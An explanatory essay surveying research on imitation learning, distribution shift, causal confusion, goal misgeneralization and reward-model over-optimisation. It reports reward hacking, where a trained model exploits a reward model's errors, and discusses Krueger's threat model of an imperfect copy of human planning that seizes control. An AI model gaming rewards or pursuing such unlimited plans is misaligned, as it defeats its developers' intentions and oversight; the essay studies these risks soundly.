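Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the sun, in units where its speed and the pull of gravity are also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so the formula predicts (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A model given only two positions needs something equivalent to this gravitational correction, whereas a model given a hundred can fit an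 ellipse through them and extend it.

Liu and colleagues tested which quantities they could read from the networks' activations with a linear formula.

| Share of variation explained | Model sees last 2 positions | Model sees last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | about 99.8% |

Shortening the network's memory cut the unexplained variation in force from about 10% to 0.1%. The data still came from the same law of gravity, so the shorter memory caused the change in what the network represented.

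The result can be called a Newtonian model only with some caution, because reading the force from a network's activations does not establish that the network uses it to predict the next position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only implicit knowledge, and only of quantities a researcher already thinks to look for. They also simplified the task, for instance by using one length of time step instead of two. Vafa and colleagues' probe tests more directly what a model does with its knowledge, because it measures how the model extends a few new labels to other cases.

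The models with the longer memory also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the poorer representation of force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew what kind of law they wanted. A bank that knew its loan officer looked only at income could similarly hide every other field from the program, but a hospital can't do this for a radiologist if nobody knows which parts of the scan she uses or how she combines them.

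### Imitating a person who is still learning

Unlike the law of gravity, a radiologist's way of working also changes. If she moves into a new specialty, what she learns there will change how she reads scans ten years from now. The earlier conditions for predicting a labeller's answers required her to stay the same, but her ability to learn is also part of the process that produces her labels.

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't pass on this ability in practice. He imagines a program called a deep Q network learning the video game Breakout. It starts by playing at random and improves by trial and error, changing its parameters as it goes. A transformer learns to predict its moves over a million steps. A developer then freezes the transformer's parameters and lets it play. Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving over millions of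 further moves, as the deep Q network would, until it played far better than anything it had seen.

His reason is that the original improves through a long chain of changes to its parameters, each building on the ones before. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effects of this chain using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while reading the game so far. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program and would eventually settle on the deep Q network itself. But a real transformer can represent far fewer programs. He says the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run those steps, and a developer who does that is running the original algorithm rather than imitating it.

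Byrnes's argument implies that a language model could imitate a person as he is today. It could also imitate him as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because the training data contain plenty of writing by people who know it. But it could not imitate the process of spending years building a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes intends this as a narrow claim, and doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they could never lead to systems far more capable than people.

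A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps of reasoning one pass can contain. Several people objected that a language model can write its conclusions down as notes and read them on the next pass, so the total number of steps has no such limit. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data and then give the model a linear algebra textbook to read. Each sentence uses concepts that can be understood only through other unfamiliar concepts. The model has to make sense of the whole text afresh on every pass, and in his view its notes are just more text it has to interpret in the same way, whereas a human student's brain would change as she studied her notes.

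Byrnes's critic replied that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, which would make a new idea quickly available on later passes. The critic agreed that current models were bad at this. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had tried removing linear algebra, so both sides were predicting the outcome.

Another objection was that Byrnes had identified a limit of transformers rather than of imitation. A network with a large internal memory that it updates at each step could in principle store another program's parameters and revise them as it ran. Byrnes agreed that such a network could exist but thought training would not produce it, and that running it would take far more computing power than running the other program directly.

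Byrnes complained that existing experiments in which one system imitates another's learning history rarely separate learning how to learn from learning good moves by watching. If someone watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat an opponent in a video game and then wins on her own second attempt, she may have copied the friend's final strategy. He proposed cutting off the histories before the teacher has finished improving and checking whether the student exceeds the best play in them. A critic cited a graph as evidence that a student had done this, then withdrew the claim because the student had probably trained on later and better play than the graph showed.

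One participant reported that a recurrent network had learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among levers with unknown payouts. The network was trained on histories of 50 pulls and kept learning up to the hundredth pull. It therefore imitated a learner beyond the length of its examples, but the learning was very simple. A program can do it by counting the pulls and wins for each lever, without any new concepts.

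The most promising reply is that a developer could write down a family of learning algorithms, all of which update their own parameters, and use a person's behaviour to find the one that most resembles her. That algorithm would then continue to learn in use. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. But the developer would have to supply a family that includes something close to human learning, much as Liu and colleagues supplied the restriction to two positions. The person's behaviour would only have to determine which member of that family she resembles.

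### A nearly correct copy of human planning

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short essay by Krueger (2019), raises the possibility that a learner could be dangerous if it copied a person's way of making decisions closely but not exactly. People often decide by planning, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should come to approximate their planning. It probably won't recover that process exactly, and a planner with slightly different aims or limits might pursue things that no person would. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, or wants only a limited amount of something, and the learner infers the same planning without the limit.

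Suppose a shop manager who considers only the next seven days must choose between an immediate saving of £100 and a new system that saves £20 a day. The system is worth £140 to her, so she chooses it, as would a planner who considered the whole future. If the system saved only £10 a day, she would value it at £70 and take the £100, but the other planner would still choose the system. Records containing only choices on which the two agree would fit both planners, and the planner with no time limit might be simpler to describe.

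Krueger is quite uncertain about the argument, noting that the copy might be close enough for its mistakes to be harmless and that developers might be able to restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this kind of danger is unlikely. Their general reason is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a system that gained such control and allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any person.

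Cohen and Hutter reconstruct Krueger's argument as a claim about simplicity. Achieving a goal in the best possible way is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. A learner might therefore explain some human actions as the best possible ones and then act in the best possible way itself, which for most goals would include taking control of everything that could interfere. They reply that the learner has to explain all of its training data, and a model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few would be more complicated than one that predicts human behaviour throughout. They add that even people's most careful work, such as spending hours choosing the words of a paper, is easy to distinguish from the behaviour of a planner that would take over the world to be sure of success.

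They also consider whether a learner might settle on a dangerous explanation because it differs only slightly from the correct one. They answer that training favours explanations that fit the data better, so an advanced learner will probably make any small change that improves the fit.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss a related worry, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, that a system able to predict human planning must contain something that can plan. They agree that it might, but they distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Suppose part of the imitator works out how someone could get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. The plan has no effect unless another part sends the emails, and they see no reason why predicting a person would require such a part. This reply is weaker when a developer connects the imitator's predicted actions to a real email account.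 Cohen and Hutter would then have to rely on their other point, that an imitator only needs to plan as imperfectly as people do.

Their reply to the simplicity argument is persuasive when the copy is a planner with no limits. Human records are full of people who go home at five, spend their savings and leave opportunities unused, and a learner that modelled them as tireless planners would predict them badly. The reply is less persuasive for Krueger's original example, in which the copy is wrong only about how far ahead a person looks or how much she wants, because the records may contain no choices like the manager's when the system saves £10 a day.

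Some revealing choices may be missing because no labeller has been in a position to make them. Nobody has taken control of humanity, partly because of what people want and partly because of what they are able to do. A copy with the same abilities as the manager would have no more opportunity than she does, but if developers made it much faster or more capable, it could face choices she never did.

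## What changes between training and use

A faster copy of the shop manager could face choices that she never faced. Ordinary programs also run under new conditions, because the world changes after training and a program's own actions can change the inputs it receives later.

### A spam filter and a new user

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) considers a spam filter that is trained on the email of its current users and then used for someone new. Several things could change. The inputs shift if she works in shipping and receives customs forms of a kind the filter has rarely seen, though she and the earlier users would agree about which of them are spam. The frequency of the labels shifts if her address has leaked and 60% of her email is spam, compared with 20% of theirs, although spam and ordinary messages each look the same as before.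 The labelling rule changes if she likes the shop newsletters that the earlier users marked as spam, so the same message now gets a different label.

A developer can correct for a shift in label frequency without any new labels. Suppose the filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of ordinary messages, and it flags 56% of the new user's email. If s is the share of spam, then

0.90 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s) = 0.56

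which gives s = 0.6. The developer can then retrain the filter on the old messages, counting each spam message three times and each ordinary message half a time, so that spam makes up 60% of the total. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues refined this method for small samples. If the filter barely distinguishes spam from ordinary messages, a small counting error changes s a great deal, so with little data they move the weights only part of the way. The method can't help with a category that was absent from training, and it goes wrong if the spam itself has changed.

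No such trick works for the newsletters, because nothing in a newsletter reveals whether its new reader wants it.

### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that separates what a developer can measure before use from what she can't. Write e_train(h) for the share of training inputs on which a rule h disagrees with the labels, and e_use(h) for the same share in use. Then

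e_use(h) ≤ e_train(h) + D + λ

D is a distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two rules the learner might choose disagree on some share of inputs in training and some share in use, and D is the largest difference between these shares for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest value of e_train(h*) + e_use(h*) that any single rule h* achieves.

The proof uses the fact that if h disagrees with a label, then either h disagrees with h* or h* disagrees with the label. Writing e(h, h*) for the share of inputs on which the two rules disagree,

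e_use(h) ≤ e_use(h*) + e_use(h, h*)
≤ e_use(h*) + e_train(h, h*) + D
≤ e_use(h*) + e_train(h) + e_train(h*) + D

and the first and third terms of the last line add up to λ.

In the loan office, the income rule and the age rule disagree on 2% of the old files. Suppose they disagree on half of the files at a new branch, and the learner can choose only between these two rules. D is then 0.48, and λ is 0 because the income rule matches the officer in both places. The bound for the age rule is 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.50, which equals its error at the new branch. The bound for the income rule is 0.48 even though it makes no errors there, so a high bound means only that the error could be high.

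The developer can estimate D from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues approximate this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does little better than chance, classifiers of that type can detect little difference between the old and new inputs. Their full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

To calculate λ, however, the developer needs labels from use. Suppose two new users receive the same mix of email as the earlier users, with newsletters making up 30%. One treats newsletters as spam, as the earlier users did, and the other wants to read them. D is 0 for both, and a filter that learned the earlier users' rule perfectly has a training error of 0. λ is also 0 for the first user. Any rule misclassifies each newsletter for either the second user or the earlier users, so her λ is 0.30, and the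 filter will get 30% of her email wrong. The developer can't tell the two users apart until they start marking messages.

Ben-David and colleagues focus on cases where λ is small. They find this plausible for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, since a word that is a noun in one kind of document is usually a noun in others. Assuming a small λ is a stronger assumption for labels that express what somebody wants.

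A few labels from the new user help. Ben-David and colleagues study learners that minimise a weighted error, with weight α on the new labels and 1 − α on the old ones. Apart from sampling error, this weighted error can differ from the error in use by at most (1 − α)(D + λ). With α at 0.75, the newsletters could distort the weighted error by at most 7.5 percentage points. But a high α makes the learner depend heavily on a few labels, so the best α depends on how many new labels there are and how much the new inputs differ from the old.

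### How small errors accumulate

A spam filter has little influence on which message arrives next, but a driver's steering determines what she sees a second later. When a program trained to copy her drives the car, its inputs depend on its own steering, including its mistakes.

Suppose the program disagrees with the driver at an average rate of ε per step in situations from her recordings, and a journey has T steps. Until its first mistake, the program is in the situations she would have been in. The chance that it makes any mistake is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over the journey, which is Tε. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that none of the recordings cover, and nothing limits its error rate there. At worst it goes on to make T mistakes in all. This gives

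expected number of mistakes ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 per step and 100 steps, the program has at most a 10% chance of leaving the driver's course. If it leaves, it can make at most 100 mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 10. If a mistake had no effect on later situations, the expected number would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this growth with the square of T. Suppose a program must write a row of identical digits, 0 or 1, by copying the previous digit, and it miscopies one digit in a thousand. In training it always has the correct previous digit, so its error rate is 0.1%. When it works alone, it copies its own mistake, and the digits stay wrong until it miscopies again. Over 100 digits, their formula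 for this kind of problem gives an average of 4.7 mistakes, 47 times as many as if mistakes did not accumulate. A language model writing a reply is also exposed to this effect, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Swamy and colleagues later used with their simulated robots. A developer first trains the learner on the expert's runs. The learner then acts, and the developer records the situations that arise. The expert labels each situation with the action she would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the earlier ones, retrains the learner on all of them and repeats the process. At the end, the developer keeps the version that performs best in a separate test. In early rounds the expert can take over some of the time, so that a poor learner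 doesn't spend the whole run in situations a better one would never reach.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off it. A learner trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and taught it little about recovering from a mistake. A learner trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

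In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. Learners trained only on its play often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in. With DAgger, the expert eventually labeled that position too, and the learner covered an average of about 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 units in each stage.

The effect was smaller in a test of reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the only part of its input the learner affected was its guess at the previous letter. Accuracy was 83.6% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger.

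The theory also explains when this kind of training should help. Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of using the learner is at most uTε. If the expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of 5, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 is 0.5. If a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back up to 10. Correct labels do not help much in situations from which even the expert could not recover.

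### When more information makes imitation worse

Even a learner that has all the information the expert used can rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the training recordings show the dashboard, a program can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, the light comes on only after the program brakes, so a program that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking.

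The driver's previous action can mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose she switches between braking and not braking in 1% of video frames. A program that repeats her previous action matches her in 99% of frames but is wrong every time she starts to brake. When the program drives, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts a journey with the brake off, it never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, using demonstrations generated by programs. They gave one set of learners the expert's previous action as an extra input, drawn as a small number on the screen in the games. Both sets predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-back examples, but the learners with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the extra input predicted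 the expert's actions better but scored lower.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent positions.

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
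| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but the program that did better on the held-back demonstrations, the usual test for choosing between programs, was the worse driver.

De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train a single network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find out which subset the expert's actions depend on. With three inputs there are eight subsets. The developer can let the network drive with different subsets and compare the results, or ask the expert about the situations where the subsets disagree most. Both methods found the right inputs on the two control tasks. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. On the Atari games, only comparing results worked.

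The number of possible subsets of inputs doubles with each added input, so nobody can try them all for a camera image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) acknowledges this limit for a robot that learns which parts of an image to use. The robot succeeded in only 2% of attempts when it received the full image. The researchers suspect both irrelevant information and too little training with the full image, so the 2% does not isolate the effect of causal confusion.

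### The coin at the end of the level

In the coin game from the argument between Simplicia and Doomimir, a simulated character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The game itself gave a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so a labeller's mistakes can't explain the result.

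A rule of "run to the end wall" would also explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, a second component that estimated future reward and guided the training, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two components, trained together on the same reward, had therefore learned different wrong rules.

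The share of coins collected is a poor test of what such an agent has learned. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignores the coin would still run into it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more random levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained kept using a simple feature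 even when it was wrong on 5% of examples. So 2% isn't a safe rule of thumb, and developers also have to know which feature to vary.

### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Training a language model against a reward model changes the inputs the reward model receives. The reward model learned from comparisons between ordinary outputs, but the language model then learns to produce whatever scores highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing what people wanted, as a kind of distribution shift. For example, if the reward model has learned to give longer replies higher scores, the language model can raise its score by writing replies longer than anyone wants.

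*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A faulty reward model gives 60% of the weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest reward.

Suppose the language model originally produces each of the first two outputs 49.5% of the time and the third 1% of the time. A common form of training multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This λ is unrelated to the best joint error, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

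| Strength of optimisation | Share of the worst output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| λ = 0.02 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| λ = 0.01 | 13% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| λ = 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, which really is better. Once the second output has almost disappeared, the only way to increase the reward is to produce more of the third. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not know when to stop.

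Not all reward model errors make optimised outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing the highest-scoring output therefore does no harm. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Optimisation then still improves true quality, but by half as much as the score. True quality declines only when the errors are larger or more common among the outputs that optimisation favours.

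### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring the decline takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's outputs against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

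One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the outputs from their original distribution by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. They found that the gold score followed

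best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With best-of-n, the gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave higher gold scores. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data beyond that. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. A penalty for moving away from the original outputs had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result might depend on their training settings.

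The gold model labelled the same text that the small models received, and its labels were consistent and contained no mistakes by its own standard. The decline must therefore have come from what the small models failed to learn from those labels. Human labels would add further problems, because people make mistakes and can be influenced by things that are not in the text.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

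More recent results are less uniform. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. It also reports a 2026 result by Wahi, in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, without making the system any more precise at identifying defects.

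Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of more data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

This is partly because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the quality of each reply is independent of the others, so the labels contain no information about replies outside the comparisons. The developer therefore can't expect to do better than the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve. They prove that, even if every reply suits every prompt, the average gain can't exceed about 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons, or 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as much data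 raises this bound by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains and fitted better than formulas in which the gain grew in proportion to M or to its square root. Real reward models generalise from one reply to another, which makes the good fit more surprising than the theory alone would suggest. The practical advice is to let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. But the result concerns a reward model's preferences, and nobody has established that the formula holds for human preferences.

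A developer can also collect new comparisons between the optimised outputs and retrain the reward model on them, much as DAgger does for actions. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

This bears on a disagreement between Doomimir and Simplicia in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. Doomimir expects any learned function to have strange errors on inputs that look ordinary to the system, and he expects a powerful optimiser to find them. Simplicia replies that inputs which fool a network often contain features that help it predict, and she is fairly hopeful that training on such inputs can correct the errors. The slower over-optimisation that Wolf and colleagues report supports her to some extent, but the gains diminish, so his worry about much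 stronger optimisers could still be right.

### Labelling a random sample during use

Christiano has proposed that people keep labelling cases after a system enters use. The system decides each case, and a random draw then determines whether a person labels it. The new labels go into further training. If the system cannot predict the draw, the labelled cases can't differ systematically from the rest, so a system that does well on the labelled cases must on average do well on the others.

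Random sampling during use addresses many of the failures described above. Among 100 randomly chosen messages, the new email user would label about 30 newsletters, and the filter would learn that she wants them. If her taste changed, her labels on later samples would reflect it. If the learner's own actions create new situations, the sample includes those too. Christiano considers the full procedure excessive for most present uses, where less demanding checks are good enough. He values it as evidence that misleading correlations in training data need not make supervised learning fail, even for very capable systems.

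However, the guarantee concerns averages, which can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a bank's program approves payments, and one decision in a million sends £10 million to a fraudster. These failures cost the bank an average of £10 per decision, which could easily be more than all its ordinary mistakes combined. A random sample of 10,000 labelled decisions has only a 1% chance of containing one of these failures. If people instead label a random 1% of all decisions, an average of 99 failures will go unlabelled before one is labelled.

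A clean record also doesn't rule out rare failures. If people label n random cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 good decisions, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million decisions.

The bank could have people check every large payment before it goes out, and a small random sample of the rest. This works if costly failures have a visible sign, such as the amount. It doesn't help with a kind of failure nobody has thought of, and if the first such failure is a disaster, a label for it comes too late to be useful.

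### Questions that people can't answer reliably

A random sample will also include cases that people cannot judge. Ben-David and colleagues allow a label to be a probability, which lets us calculate the effect. If people are equally likely to give either of two answers for an input, any rule will disagree with them half the time on that input. If 20% of the inputs in use are like this, no rule can have an error below 10%, however much data the learner gets.

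If people are guessing, as when a layperson has to say which of two long proofs is correct, their labels contain no information about the answer. But few people guess at random. If they prefer the proof with tidier notation, a learner can predict their labels from the notation, and its measured error will fall while it learns nothing about which proofs are correct. Having them label more cases that come up in use would strengthen the learner's reliance on notation. The question about the proofs at least has a correct answer, so anyone who needs it can wait for a specialist to spend a month on the question and then use her label instead.

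For other questions, the labeler has no answer until she considers them. Someone who has never thought about whether Yudkowsky's patient on life support is still alive may answer one way at first, another way if the question mentions the patient's family, and a third after a week of discussion. Her labels for ordinary patients are consistent with all three answers. A learner could predict her first reaction or her considered view, and either prediction would reflect something true about her. To measure the learner's error on such a question, someone must first choose which of her answers should count as the label.

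## Labels that reveal more of the labeller's reasoning

The loan officer's decision on an ordinary file doesn't show whether income or age led to it, but the bank could also ask her to alter a refused file until she would approve it, list the features that should not affect the decision, give her reason, or write down each step she took. Any of these would add information about how she decides, but the trainer would also need a way to make the learner use it.

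### Pairs with one deliberate difference

Suppose the officer refuses a 28-year-old on £27,000. The bank asks her to make the smallest change that would lead her to approve the file, and she raises the income to £31,000. The two files form a counterfactual pair, meaning they are almost identical but have different labels. The age rule gives the same answer to both, so it must be wrong about one of them. If she did this with all 1,000 files and changed only incomes, the age rule would be wrong on 1,000 of the 2,000 files, compared with 20 of the original 1,000. Nobody needs to suspect age in advance, because the officer chooses what to change. In the counterfactual active learning that Sen and colleagues studied, an auditor had to pick a suspicious feature first.

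A trainer can simply add the edited files to the others, but the learner then has no record of which file came from which. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, make use of the pairing itself. Let g be the gradient of the learner's score at the refused file x, which is the direction in which a small change to the file raises the score fastest. Let x′ be the approved version. They add this penalty to the usual error:

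1 − g · (x′ − x) / (|g| · |x′ − x|)

The penalty is 0 if the gradient points in the direction of the edit, 1 if it is at right angles to it, and 2 if it points the opposite way. With income in tens of thousands of pounds and age in decades, the officer's edit is (0.4, 0). The penalty is then 0 for a score that rises only with income, 1 for a score that rises only with age, and about 0.29 for a score that rises equally with both.

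One test used film reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse their sentiment. The table shows how often models classified the sentiment of a text correctly.

| Training | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 82.6% | 55.3% | 78.6% | 61.0% | 82.8% |
| Original and edited reviews | 82.0% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 87.4% |
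| Both, with the gradient penalty | 83.8% | 91.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% |

Most of the improvement on edited reviews came from having edited examples, and the penalty added 2.5 points. On texts from the three other websites, the edited examples and the penalty both helped less. When Teney and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen pairs, accuracy on edited reviews fell to 52.0%, so the penalty's benefit came from the pairing.

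Edited examples can also make models less accurate. In another task, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Adding edited examples lowered accuracy on a separate dataset from 46.0% to 42.4%, perhaps because the edited sentences were unnatural. The penalty raised it to 46.8%. Teney and colleagues used simple language models and little data, so the gains may differ for current models.

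A program can also make the edits. For a third task, naming the objects in photographs, a program painted out objects that people had already marked, leaving, for example, a surfboard with nobody on it. The researchers tested the models on combinations of objects that never occurred in training. Their measure of precision rose from 54.8% to 56.0% with the edited photographs and to 57.7% with the penalty.

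The method can mislead a learner when the labeller considers several features. Suppose the officer approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts by £30,000. She could make a refused file acceptable by raising the income or lowering the debts. If she always raises the income, the gradient penalty for her own rule is 0.29, because the rule also responds to debts. A learner could reduce the penalty by ignoring debts, but the officer's edits are only evidence that income matters to her. She may also care about the features she left unchanged.

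### Labels for features that should not matter

A patient's sex affects the whole image in a chest X-ray, so a hospital can't hide it from a program the way a bank can hide an applicant's age. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) uses an extra label for the unwanted feature. This label is needed only during training.

The first part gives each example a weight. If y is the ordinary label and v is the extra one, the weight is

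u = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

In the loan records, half of the applicants are over forty, and the officer approves half of all applicants. Older applicants she approves make up 49% of the records, so each has a weight of 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51. Younger applicants she approves make up 1%, so each has a weight of 25. After weighting, age and approval are independent, and the age rule's error rises from 2% to 50%.

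But half of the total weight now rests on 20 of the 1,000 files, so a few odd decisions among those 20 could change what the program learns. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted files are about as informative as 78 equally weighted ones.

The second part reduces this instability. The network computes a list of internal numbers for each input, and Makar and colleagues add a penalty for any difference in the distribution of these numbers between inputs where v is 0 and inputs where v is 1. In the weighted loan records, young and old applicants have the same distribution of high and low incomes, so a network that represents only whether income exceeds £30,000 incurs no penalty, but one that represents age does. Without the weights, representing income would also incur a penalty, because most of the older applicants are high earners.

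Makar and colleagues tested the method on pneumonia detection. They selected training X-rays so that most of the women had pneumonia and most of the men did not, which allowed a network to use sex as a shortcut. They then tested the networks on patients among whom sex did not help predict pneumonia. The table gives the chance that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5.

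| Method | Sex still predicts pneumonia | Sex does not predict pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training did badly even where the shortcut still worked, and its results varied widely over the five runs, so the shortcut can't be its only problem. A more informative comparison is with weights alone, in which the penalty raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75.

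The method requires every combination of the two labels to occur in the training data. If the officer had approved no young applicants, P(y, v) would be zero for that combination and the weight would be undefined. Someone must also know which shortcut to label, as Makar and colleagues acknowledge. Their version handles only one yes-or-no feature.

This kind of label also describes what the trainer wants, which may differ from what the labeller does. If the officer secretly preferred older applicants, the method would teach the program to decide differently from her. A bank might want that, but the program would then copy her less faithfully.

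### Reasons for a preference

Comparisons between two outputs reveal even less about the labeller's reasoning than categories do, because the outputs usually differ in many ways at once. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red in training, a reward model can predict every choice from colour. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a rationale, the labeller's stated reason for a preference, such as "the cube is larger".

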